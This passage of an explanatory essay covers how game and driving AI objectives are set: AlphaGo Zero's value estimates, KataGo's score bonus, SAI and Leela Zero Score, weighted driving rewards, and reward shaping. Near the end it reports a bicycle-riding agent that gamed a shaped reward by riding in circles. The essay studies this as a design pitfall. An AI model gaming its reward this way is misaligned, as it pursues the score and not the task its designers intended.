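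AlphaGo Zero labels every position with the game's final result. That label can be misleading in a single game, so the program relies on averaging over millions of games to correct the errors. Once its estimates of the chance of winning are roughly right, they also solve much of the credit assignment problem. If a player's estimated chance of winning stays near 60% for 80 moves and then drops to 30% after the next one, that move was probably the mistake, and this can be inferred before the game ends.

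### The objective is simple but the value estimate is not

The objective function for Go can be written in one line. The value estimate that guides AlphaGo Zero's play comes from a network with about 23 million weights in the smaller version and 46 million in the larger (counted from the layers that Silver and colleagues describe). The two have different roles, although people often call both "what the program is trying to maximise". The rules fix the objective, so it is always correct about who won, whereas the value estimate is a forecast and can be wrong.

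The network's value for a position is a forecast of the average result. Suppose Black wins seven out of ten games from positions that the network gives the same value. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the value that minimizes the total squared error is the mean result, (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. This mean also depends on who is playing, and the training games are all between copies of the same program. Under perfect play, with a komi of 7.5, every position is won for one side, so its true value is either +1 or −1. A value of 0.4 therefore reflects the players' mistakes as well as the position.

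KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack illustrate the difference. Its objective was perfectly clear, but its value estimate was badly wrong.

Earlier chess programs had a value function that people wrote by hand. Silver and colleagues describe how Stockfish, the leading program at the time, added up weighted scores for material, pawn structure, king safety and other features. AlphaGo Zero had no handwritten value function for Go. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed an understanding of territory, influence and which groups could survive. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later dropped some of them for new ones. Unlike people, who learn about ladders (long zigzag chases) in their first lessons, it learned them surprisingly late.

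Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It remained better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting professionals' moves (54% correct against 49%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitating good players is a different objective from winning, and the program trained to win was better at Go.

AlphaGo Zero had a little more to work with than wins and losses. It had the exact rules and could use them to simulate any continuation, which a robot in a kitchen can't do. Its designers treated rotated and mirrored boards as equivalent and chose a type of network that suits a grid. It also played 4.9 million games in the first three days. The objective alone doesn't explain the program's strength, since the same rule can score a program that moves at random.

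### Making room for draws

AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which is enough in a game that always has a winner. Its successor, AlphaZero, also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess), which can end in draws. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues therefore had it estimate the *expected outcome*, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The formula for the training loss stayed the same.

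With three possible results, the choice of numbers assigned to them starts to matter. In a chess position with two plans, the safe plan might win 20% of the time, draw 60% and lose 20%, while the risky plan might win 45% and lose 55%.

| Scoring rule | Safe plan | Risky plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | 0.20 | 0.45 | Risky |
| +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | 0 | −0.10 | Safe |
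| 3 for a win, 1 for a draw, 0 for a loss (as in football leagues) | 1.20 | 1.35 | Risky |

The usual chess tournament scores of 1, ½ and 0 are equivalent to +1, 0 and −1 because a draw is still halfway between a win and a loss. Football's scoring isn't equivalent, because a draw is worth only a third of a win. AlphaZero's designers had to decide what a draw was worth, and a different decision would have produced a different style of chess. Go needs no such decision. A Go program that maximises its chance of winning gains nothing by winning by more than half a point.

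### What the programs achieved

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the methods involved, reports that AlphaGo's win over Lee surprised experts in computer games, who had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) points out that most of the program's components were fairly standard, and agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it very simple.

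After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, under the same time limits, and won all of them. It ran on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. Winning all 100 games is consistent with any true win rate above about 96%. A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, and the ratings below are for that version.

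| Program | Notable result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero without search | None | 3,055 |

Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as the program that had beaten the professional Fan Hui 5–0. Search added more than 2,100 points to its Elo rating. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan and Lee Sedol when they calculated these ratings, so that self-play would not inflate them.

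AlphaZero trained separately for each of its three games. In chess, after nine hours of training, it won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. In shogi, after 12 hours, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the reigning computer champion. In Go, after 13 days, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, not the stronger version that had trained for 40. Training was this quick only because 5,000 TPUs were generating games at the same time.

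AlphaZero's chess surprised people who knew the older programs. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program sacrificed pieces early in a game for advantages that came much later. This makes sense because its objective didn't include keeping pieces.

### What has followed

Search during training may not be necessary. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program called QZero without it. QZero also started from scratch, and after five months on seven graphics processors it played at a level comparable to AlphaGo's.

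*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) replaces the target *z*. The program looks one move ahead and uses the best value it finds there as the target for the current position, rather than waiting for the end of the game. Information about results then spreads backward one move at a time. The researchers tested this method on Connect Four and on Hex, a connection game, with a small 7-by-7 board. Perfect solvers exist for both, so the researchers could measure how wrong each value was, which is impossible in Go. The method learned more accurate values than their version of AlphaZero.

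It also played well with very little computing. In Hex it clearly beat AlphaZero while evaluating at most 49 positions per move to AlphaZero's 512. In Connect Four it evaluated at most seven and was only slightly weaker. On a 9-by-9 Go board it lost to a program that searched, but using its values in that program's search made the program stronger. Boige and colleagues conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values. They haven't tried full-size Go, so this remains a conjecture for that game.

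In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu found that an AlphaZero program trained on final results played Connect Four and Chomp (a game of eating squares off a grid) well but not perfectly. When they added correct moves from a solver to its training, it played perfect games on one Chomp board of 10 by 11 squares, and in Connect Four it made its first mistake later in the game.

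Self-play has also spread to games in which players can't see everything. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, learned Stratego from 163 million games against itself. It beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws. Because Stratego hides the opponent's pieces, Ataraxos has a second network that predicts what they are before the program searches.

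Hassabis regards AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it learns by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each proof either passes or fails, so the result is about as clear-cut as a win or a loss in Go. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof was the first AI system to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

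## What changes when points count as well as the result?

In May 2017 AlphaGo won the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. Ke played Black and finished seven points ahead on the board, but AlphaGo received 7.5 points of komi. VentureBeat reported that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said at the press conference afterward that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. Given a choice, it takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". This pattern was not visible in AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol the year before because they all ended in resignation, so the scores were never counted.

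When a program plays this way, a narrow win is weak evidence of a close game. SAI, the program for the 9-by-9 board, beat Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, by 2.5 points in an even game. Morandin and colleagues then raised SAI's penalty by two points after each win. SAI won with penalties of two and four points, lost with six, and won with six after the players swapped colours. Five games aren't many, but SAI was probably further ahead of Oh than the 2.5-point win suggested.

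### Safe play when ahead, wild play when behind

The chance of winning depends on the expected margin and on how uncertain that margin is. If we assume the final margin follows a bell curve, we can compare a simple move with a complicated one, first for a player who is ahead and then for one who is behind.

| Situation | Move | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
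| Ahead | Complicated | +5 | 15 | 63% |
| Ahead | Simple | +3 | 1.5 | 98% |
| Behind | Simple | −5 | 3 | 5% |
| Behind | Complicated | −8 | 15 | 30% |

If only the result counts, the player who is ahead should give up two points to make the game safe, and the player who is behind should give up three to make it chaotic. Both moves lower the average margin of the player who makes them.

Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022), in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, also conclude that in games with an element of chance, a player who is behind has the best chance of winning by choosing actions that make the score more variable. Go has no random events, but they argue that a player who can't calculate everything is in much the same position as one who faces them.

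Go players call the inefficient moves of a program that is ahead *slack*. According to *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020), people first took AlphaGo's slack moves for mistakes, and most programs start playing such moves at a win rate of roughly 98%. This pattern helps to catch cheats. In one online game, a suspected cheat's moves were almost perfect until the estimated win rate reached 98% at move 86, then became less efficient while the win rate stayed the same.

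A mistake can affect the win rate and the score very differently. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen give the example of a one-point mistake, which might lower the win rate by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end. In a game with a large handicap, the player who started ahead can lose point after point while their win rate stays above 90%. When the lead runs out, the win rate suddenly flips, although the last mistake was no worse than the earlier ones.

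Slack moves do no harm if the program estimates its winning chances correctly, but if the estimate is slightly wrong, the points the program gave away may matter. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, note that slack moves sometimes give away enough of an advantage to change the result.

Some of the wild moves are also real mistakes. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, the only one Lee won, AlphaGo played a string of bad moves once it had fallen behind. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily answer. Such a threat loses points or uses up a later opportunity, so it lowers the real chance of winning. Kierulf explains that the search averages over the opponent's replies. If 95% of the simulations try the correct answer and 5% try something else, the threat gets credit for the 5%, even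 though a professional is sure to answer it. Kierulf would instead score such a move by the opponent's best reply. This is an outsider's diagnosis, but a plausible one, and it would make these moves errors by AlphaGo's own objective.

### One position, three objectives

Suppose a program has to choose among three moves near the end of a game on the full board. Move A almost always wins, but only by half a point. Move B usually wins by a lot but sometimes loses badly. Move C wins as often as A, with a margin five points larger.

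| Move | Margin if it wins | Margin if it loses | Chance of winning | Average margin | KataGo's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| B | 20 | −10 | 0.85 | 15.5 | 0.90 |
| C | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.99 | 5.44 | 1.07 |

A program that counts only wins has no reason to choose C over A, so it might play either. An observer who saw it play A would call the move slack.

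A program that maximises the average margin chooses B. It would still choose B over C if B's chance of winning were only 52%, because B's average margin would be 0.52 × 20 − 0.48 × 10 = 5.6. It would choose B over A even if B lost more than 60% of the time. Morandin and colleagues object to using the margin as a reward because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain win by half a point.

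KataGo's objective combines the two. For a final margin of *x* points, Wu defines the utility as

*u*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>) / *b*)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is a bonus for points. In it, *b* is the width of the board (19), *c* sets how much points matter, and *x*<sub>0</sub> is the margin at which the bonus is zero. The table uses *x*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and *c* = 0.5, the value of *c* at the start of KataGo's main training run. Wu lowered *c* to 0.4 after two days.

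The arctangent rises steeply near zero and then flattens out. A win by 20 points earns a bonus of 0.26, and a win by 100 earns 0.44, so the first 20 points are worth more than the next 80. This stops the program from taking big risks for enormous wins. The bonus always lies between −0.5 and +0.5, so any win scores higher than any loss.

C comes first because it wins as often as A and earns a larger bonus. The bonus can also outweigh a lower chance of winning. If B won 95% of the time instead of 85%, its utility would be 1.14 and it would rank above C under KataGo's objective, even though it would win four percentage points less often. B and C have equal utility when B wins about 92% of the time.

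In practice, KataGo sets *x*<sub>0</sub> at the start of each search to the margin that its network currently predicts, rather than to zero. Suppose that margin is a win by 40 points. A 41st point would add only 0.003 to the utility if the curve were centred on zero, but it adds 0.017 with the curve centred on 40. The utility therefore still rewards efficient play in a game that is practically won. The same final score can also have a different utility at different turns, so the objective changes slightly from move to move.

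Wu added the bonus mainly to make KataGo more useful to people who want their games analysed, and to improve its play in handicap games like the one against Shin Jin-seo. A program that gives a handicap starts behind, which is when counting only wins leads to wild play.

### Ranking the outcomes without weighing them

Schmidt and colleagues call KataGo's bonus "an ad hoc curve, tuned by hand", though one that works well, and they tried to do without it. Their program needs only an ordering of outcomes, such as "any win beats any loss, and a bigger win beats a smaller one". Its reward for a game is the fraction of recent training games that ended in a worse outcome, so a result better than 70% of them gets a reward of 0.7.

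They tested this on a small game with two chess kings on a 3-by-9 board. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opposite end, and the secondary aim is to win quickly. A version that learned only from wins, draws and losses took time to unlearn moves that kept a winning position but postponed the win until the game hit the move limit and counted as a draw. Even at the end of training, it didn't resist as long as it could in lost positions. The version with ranked outcomes started slowly because it had no earlier games to compare with, but then learned to play well without anyone choosing a weight for speed.

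However, ranking results against recent games does not remove the trade-off between winning and points. Suppose a program ranks Go results by margin, its reward is the share of recent results it beats, and half of its recent games were losses. A win by 0.5 points beats 51% of recent results, a win by 5.5 beats 65%, and a win by 20 beats 90%. A loss by 0.5 beats 49% and a loss by 10 beats 20%. Move A then earns an average reward of 0.51, C earns 0.65, and B earns 0.80. The program prefers B, the risky move, just as it does when it maximises the margin. The distribution of recent games determines how much winning counts relative to points, and no designer has checked whether that balance is sensible.

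As a remedy, Schmidt and colleagues propose an extra bonus for any win, but somebody has to choose its size. They expected the method to suit Go but hadn't yet tried it there.

A strict tiebreaker would avoid the problem in principle. The program would maximise its chance of winning and compare points only when two moves had exactly the same chance. With C and A both at 0.99, it would choose C. But a program can only estimate these chances, and if it estimated A at 0.9901 and C at 0.9900, it would choose A and give up five points for a difference that is probably noise.

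### A program trained on the margin alone

Go programmers have long believed that training a program directly on the score margin doesn't work. It should work with perfect play. Go has no element of chance, so a player who always gets the best possible margin also wins whenever a win is possible. Problems should arise only when players are uncertain what their moves will lead to, as all real players are.

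To test the belief, Pasqualini and colleagues trained Leela Zero Score, a 9-by-9 version of the open-source program Leela Zero, to predict and maximise the final margin. It learned from 1.4 million games against itself. Wins still determined which network was kept, since a new network had to beat the old one to replace it, as in AlphaGo Zero's training.

The best network then played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers. It lost 14 of them, although it had a clear advantage in several. Its single win came in one of the five games in which it searched 20,000 positions per move instead of 400. It rarely gave up a few stones to get a better result elsewhere. Consistent with the preference for move B over moves A and C, it often tried to increase its lead in balanced positions when a narrow win was available, and lost the game by overreaching.

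Pasqualini and colleagues also played it against networks from SAI's training, which had learned from wins and losses. The ratings are on SAI's own scale, where a network that plays at random is rated 0, so they aren't comparable with AlphaGo's.

| SAI network's rating | Games won by Leela Zero Score |
|---|---|
| about 2,000 | 98.5% |
| about 2,500 | 92.5% |
| about 3,000 | 48.0% |
| about 3,500 | 15.5% |

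After comparable amounts of training, Leela Zero Score was about 1,500 points weaker than SAI. The Elo formula predicts that it would win roughly one game in 5,600 against SAI's best network, but this estimate is shaky. Leela Zero Score won 48% of its games against a network rated 3,000, so the formula predicts that it would win only 5% against one rated 3,500, but it won three times as many.

A gap this large is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a single training run. Pasqualini and colleagues adjusted the network's size and learning rate by intuition during training, and other choices might have suited the margin better. SAI also differed in ways besides its objective, such as promoting new networks without testing them first. One serious attempt to train on the margin produced a much weaker player, with the faults that the arithmetic predicts, but the experiment doesn't show that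 every such attempt would fail or how much of the 1,500-point gap is due to the objective.

Something similar happened in Coup, a bluffing card game in which players collect coins and eliminate one another. *CoupVisor* (2026) compares a reward for coins gained and players eliminated with a reward for going on to win. The choice of reward, not the learning algorithm, determined which learned policies won. However, the coin reward also included a point for copying the move in a recorded game, so the comparison isn't purely between coins and wins.

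### How many points could the program give away?

SAI gets at the margin without using it as a reward. It still learns only from wins and losses, but its network estimates how the chance of winning would change if one player received extra points. For *x* bonus points, the estimate is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−β(α + *k* + *x*)</sup>)

This is an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*. The network supplies α, the player's expected lead on the board, and β, which measures how settled the game is. *k* is the komi, counted as +7.5 for White and −7.5 for Black.

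Suppose the network predicts that Black will finish 12 points ahead on the board, which is 4.5 after komi, and β is 0.5. Black's chance of winning is 90%. If Black had to give away four points, the chance would fall to 56%, and giving away eight would lower it to 15%. Earlier in the game β might be only 0.1, and the same lead of 4.5 points would give Black a 61% chance.

A single result can't determine two numbers, because many different curves give the same chance of winning at one komi. Morandin and colleagues solved this with *branching*. They started about a third of SAI's training games from a position in an earlier game and changed the komi so that the network estimated equal chances for both sides. The network therefore trained on many natural positions with unusual komis, and learned where each curve crosses 50%.

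The curve helps most in lopsided games. Say that β is 1 and the program chooses between a move that leaves it 20 points ahead and one that leaves it 15 ahead. Both give a chance of winning above 99.9999%, so the search can't distinguish them. If the program instead calculates its chance of winning after giving away 17.5 points, the two moves give 92% and 8%.

The idea is older than neural networks. A note by Althöfer quotes the programmer Petr Baudis, who blamed tree search's poor moves in lopsided positions on a "low signal-to-noise ratio". The usual remedy is to change the komi inside the program until the game looks close. Kierulf's program, SmartGo, does this, but Kierulf doubted that it would work for AlphaGo, whose network had learned who was ahead but not by how much. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo's developers used the same method to study one problem position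 (Jane Street is the trading firm where Wu worked). They wanted the best score, not just a win, so they set the komi to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, because every point can then decide the game.

SAI has settings for how strongly it uses imaginary penalties. At the mildest setting, it considers only the real chance of winning. At the strongest, it always plays as though the game were even, so it tries to gain every point it can. Morandin and colleagues tested the settings with three strong networks, in 400 games per setting for each network. The weaker opponent in the table is somewhere between a strong amateur and a professional, and the other is an ordinary copy of the same network.

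| Penalties used | Wins as White against the weaker opponent | Average margin of those wins | Wins as White against a copy | Wins as Black against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 30.0% |
| Average of all penalties up to the one that makes the game even | 96.5% | 16.6 | 57.3% | 11.5% |
| Average of the larger penalties only | 85.2% | 28.9 | 50.8% | 0.5% |
| Always the penalty that makes the game even | 80.8% | 31.2 | 43.8% | 0.5% |

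The second setting more than doubles the winning margin against the weaker opponent, and the program still wins almost as many games. Against an equal opponent, it wins fewer games with every step toward points, and the drop is largest when it plays Black. With a komi of 7.5, Black starts a little behind on the small board. A program that is behind gets imaginary bonus points instead of penalties, so it plays as though it didn't need to catch up.

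Most of that damage disappears if the program pursues points only when it is winning. Morandin and colleagues switched the third setting on only while the estimated chance of winning was above 70%. Black's win rate against the copy recovered from under 1% to 28.7%, close to the original 30%, and its winning margins were still almost six points larger than with no penalties.

One exception came when the researchers gave the weaker opponent an advantage so large that two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of their games. With a moderate amount of imaginary help, these two won 12% and 22.5%, while the third network's results didn't change. For the two that improved, maximising the *estimated* chance of winning was therefore not the best way to win. A likely reason is that SAI's estimates, learned through self-play, describe games against an equally strong player. A weak opponent will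 probably make mistakes later, and steady play keeps the game close enough to profit from them.

### Predicting the score and maximising it

KataGo also uses points in training, which is easy to confuse with the bonus in its utility. Its network learns to predict the final margin and who will own each intersection on the board, as well as the winner. These predictions add terms to the training loss, but they don't affect whether KataGo's objective ranks a win by 20 points above a win by 5.

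Counting points helps with credit assignment. Suppose Black loses because a group in one corner dies, and the network had given Black a 90% chance of owning that corner. The result alone shows only that something in the position was worse for Black than the network estimated. With ownership as a target, each point in the corner contributes an error of 2.30 (−log 0.1), while a point elsewhere whose owner the network predicted correctly with 90% confidence contributes 0.11 (−log 0.9). Training can then correct the part of the evaluation that was wrong. The winner depends on the margin, and the margin is a sum over the points on the board, so one game supplies several hundred training targets instead of one.

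The score prediction has two loss terms. One rewards putting probability on the exact margin. The other accounts for how far the prediction is from that margin, so if Black wins by 6.5, the penalty is much smaller for a confident forecast of 5.5 than for one of 29.5.

To measure the effect, Wu trained the full version of KataGo and several versions that each lacked one component, for about two days each. The full version reached a rating of 1,329, while the version without the ownership and score predictions reached 1,139. A lead of 190 rating points means winning about three games out of four, and Wu estimates that the weaker version would have needed 1.65 times as much training to catch up. No other component Wu removed made a larger difference.

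This is good evidence that information about points makes a program better at winning, but not that maximising points does. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because KataGo's bonus relies on the predicted score, and removing the prediction may have disturbed the bonus too. But Leela Zero Score had plenty of information about points and played badly, so the information alone can't make up for a poor objective.

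### Which program plays better?

In July 2019 Morandin and colleagues ran a comparison in which the measures give different results. A very strong Leela Zero network, which maximises its chance of winning, played 200 games as White against the weaker SAI network from the table above. SAI's strongest network, using the second setting, played 200 games against the same opponent. The researchers picked 20 of each program's wins at random, removed the names and shuffled the games. Two strong amateurs, working separately, then estimated the scores and looked for moves by the winner that wasted points.

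| Measure | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Games won out of 200 | 200 | 194 |
| Average margin in the 20 sampled wins | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Sampled wins without wasted moves | 11 | 18 |
| KataGo's utility, if every win has the average margin | 1.19 | at least 1.25 |

The last row applies KataGo's formula to a 9-by-9 board with *c* = 0.5 and the curve centred on zero. By that measure, SAI's larger wins outweigh its six losses. Leela Zero is better if only wins count, though not by much. If the two programs were equally likely to win, a split as uneven as six losses to none would still happen about 3% of the time.

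Leela Zero and SAI are different programs, so their objectives may not explain the whole difference in margins. Comparing SAI's own settings is cleaner because the networks are identical. As White against the weaker opponent, SAI wins 97.2% of its games with the ordinary setting and 80.8% with the setting that always treats the game as even. But its wins average 7.5 points with the ordinary setting and 31.2 with the other. Even if the point-seeking version lost all its remaining games by the largest margin the small board allows, it would still have the higher average margin over all its games. Treating the game as even therefore makes the same network better at collecting points but worse at winning.

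If Leela Zero Score wins only an estimated one game in 5,600 against SAI's best network, its average margin must be negative, because even a win that covered the whole board couldn't make up for thousands of losses by at least half a point. That remains true if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. SAI, which learned from wins and losses, is then better both at winning and at the objective Leela Zero Score trained on.

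## What makes an objective complex, and where does learning from past actions come in?

AlphaGo Zero learned from its own past games with a simple win-or-loss objective. So learning from past actions doesn't distinguish complex objectives from simple ones, although people sometimes describe complex objectives as those that make an agent learn this way.

"Learning from past actions" can mean three things:

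- The agent learns how to achieve a fixed objective, as AlphaGo Zero did.
- The objective depends on the agent's history, so the same action can earn different scores depending on what the agent did before.
- A program learns the objective itself, for example as a reward model that predicts people's judgements.

Only the last two make the objective complex. An objective that combines several aims is also complex, even if nothing about it involves learning.

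### Learning to guess coins

The Two Coins Game, from Legg and Hutter, shows an agent learning while its objective stays fixed. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is either $1 or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one.

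Suppose instead that each coin lands heads 80% of the time. The chance of exactly one head is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the chance of two is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A player who always guesses one earns an average of $0.32 a round, while a player who has learned the bias guesses two and earns $0.64. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who guesses one for the first 20 rounds and then switches to two earns about $634 on average, compared with $320 for a player who always guesses one.

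The objective is always $1 for a correct guess, and only the agent's guesses change. The agent's policy can use everything the agent has observed, even though the rule scores each round separately.

Learning doesn't always raise the score. Guessing two heads is better only if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time. At 60%, one head is still the most likely result (48% against 36%), so an agent that has learned the bias perfectly does no better than one that has learned nothing. A program whose designer knew about the 80% coins could also guess two from the first round and earn an average of $0.64 a round without learning anything. A judge who wants to measure learning therefore has to change the coins. If the new coins landed tails 80% of the time, that program would average $0.04 a round, while the learner would soon recover.

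### Safety, speed and comfort

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a game like Go may have a single clear objective, but argue that agents in less restricted settings usually have to balance several. The usual method is to score each objective separately, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results.

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slow lorry. The car can overtake at once, wait for a longer gap, or stay behind. Each option gets a score out of ten for safety, speed and comfort. The last two columns show the weighted totals when one aim counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each.

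| Option | Safety | Speed | Comfort | Total, mostly safety | Total, mostly speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake at once | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Wait for a longer gap | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Stay behind | 10 | 2 | 9 | 8.2 | 5.0 |

If safety has the largest weight, the best action is to stay behind. If speed does, the best action is to overtake at once.

No set of weights makes waiting for a longer gap the best option, even though it's a sensible compromise. On each aim, the average mark of the other two options (7, 6 and 6.5) is at least as high as the mark for waiting, so one of the two always has a higher total. Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighted sums in general can miss some of the best compromises, whatever the weights.

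A hard constraint can lead the car to choose the compromise. If it takes the fastest option with at least 7 for safety, it waits. Multiplying the marks together also favours waiting, which scores 210, compared with 180 for staying behind and 160 for overtaking at once. So a single number can favour the compromise as long as it isn't a weighted sum.

A recent driving benchmark combines the two methods. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, score each drive as

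(no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (reached the goal) × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring)

Each of the first three terms is 1 or 0, so a comfortable ride can't make up for a crash. The choice of formula can change which program ranks higher. In 1,000 busy traffic situations, a simple rule-based program that follows its lane and keeps its distance scored at least 94 out of 100 for comfort, alignment and centring, but it reached its goal only 15% of the time. A program trained by reinforcement learning scored 28, 69 and 63 on those measures and reached its goal 80% of the time. The benchmark gives the two programs 15 and 48 points out of 100, respectively, whereas a plain average of all six measures would have given them 83 and 73.

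### The exchange rates in a driving reward

Distelzweig and colleagues also trained simulated drivers to serve as traffic for testing other programs. To give the drivers different styles, they used three sets of weights for one reward function with eleven terms. The table converts the main terms into points, using the simulator's ten steps per second.

| Event | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
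| Reaching the goal | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Crashing at 36 km/h | −1.3 | −4 | −4 |
| One second over the driver's speed limit | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The driver's speed limit | 162 km/h | 72 km/h | 36 km/h |
| One second too close to a collision | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Too close" means a collision is less than | 1 s away | 3 s away | 8 s away |
| One second of harsh braking or acceleration | 0 | −0.15 | −0.33 |

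Some of the trade-offs are strange. The Normal weights penalize four seconds of speeding as much as a crash at 36 km/h. The Cautious weights penalize 12 seconds of harsh braking as much as that same crash.

The weights also imply how much risk is acceptable. A parked car scores about 0. If every drive ends either at the goal or in a crash at 36 km/h, and we ignore the smaller terms, then under the Normal weights driving scores higher on average than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below 20%. At exactly 20%, the average score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. With the Aggressive weights, the limit is 43%.

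Knox and colleagues ran this kind of check on older self-driving rewards. Seven of the nine they could evaluate scored a drive that crashed halfway higher than staying parked, a mistake the 2026 reward avoids. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing game. A reward that allows one crash for every four arrivals would fail that test too.

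The trained Normal driver was much safer than its reward required. It caused a collision in 3.7% of the busy situations, and cutting the collision weight from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate only to 4.9%. This is probably because a driver can usually avoid a crash and still reach the goal, so the weight matters only in the few situations where it can't do both.

It's hard to tell from a set of weights how an agent will drive. Removing the comfort penalty raised the Normal driver's comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive, and had the side effect of making it drive 0.84 metres per second faster. Halving its speed limit added 4.21 violations per drive, presumably because it braked more often. The Cautious driver had many more comfort violations than the Normal one, although its penalty for them was more than twice as large. Cutting the weight on lane alignment to a fiftieth of its value had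 no clear effect.

This helps explain why designers tune weights by trial and error, as did all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm and the situations in which the designer tested it.

Distelzweig and colleagues trained a single network to drive in many styles. They drew new weights at random for every driver in every training run and gave the network those weights as an input, a method known as *reward conditioning*. The network learned to drive well for whatever weights it received, so the researchers could later choose a style by entering its weights. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the same method with twelve weights. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) uses random weights to fill the roads with varied drivers. A collision ends the drive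 only for drivers whose collision weight is in the upper half of the range, so they also lose all the rewards they would have earned later.

Adding terms to the reward didn't make the drivers more robust. Distelzweig and colleagues compared a simple reward (for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road) with a complex one that also covered comfort and lane-keeping. Drivers trained with either reward rarely hit copies of themselves but collided far more often with traffic that followed a different set of rules. The gap was wider for the complex reward. This resembles KataGo's trouble with opponents unlike itself.

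### Bonuses along the way

Designers add some terms to a driving reward only because they make good driving easier to learn. For example, they may reward the car for staying exactly in the middle of its lane, which few passengers care about. Adding intermediate rewards to help an agent learn, much as Newell suggested for games, is called *reward shaping*, and it can backfire badly.

The classic example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point,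 because on each lap it collected the bonus while riding toward the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they proved that a designer can safely add any bonus of the form

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the current situation and *s*′ is the next one. Φ is a *potential*, a function that gives each situation a number, for instance a higher number for situations closer to the goal. γ is the discount factor, which reduces a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as 0.42.

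Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle on a row of four squares. Suppose it starts at the left end, with the goal just beyond the right end. Each move scores −1, except the move into the goal, which scores 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1). The table compares a careless bonus of 3 points for every move to the right except the one into the goal with a bonus based on potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four squares and 9 for the goal.

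| | True reward | Careless bonus added | Potential-based bonus added |
|---|---|---|---|
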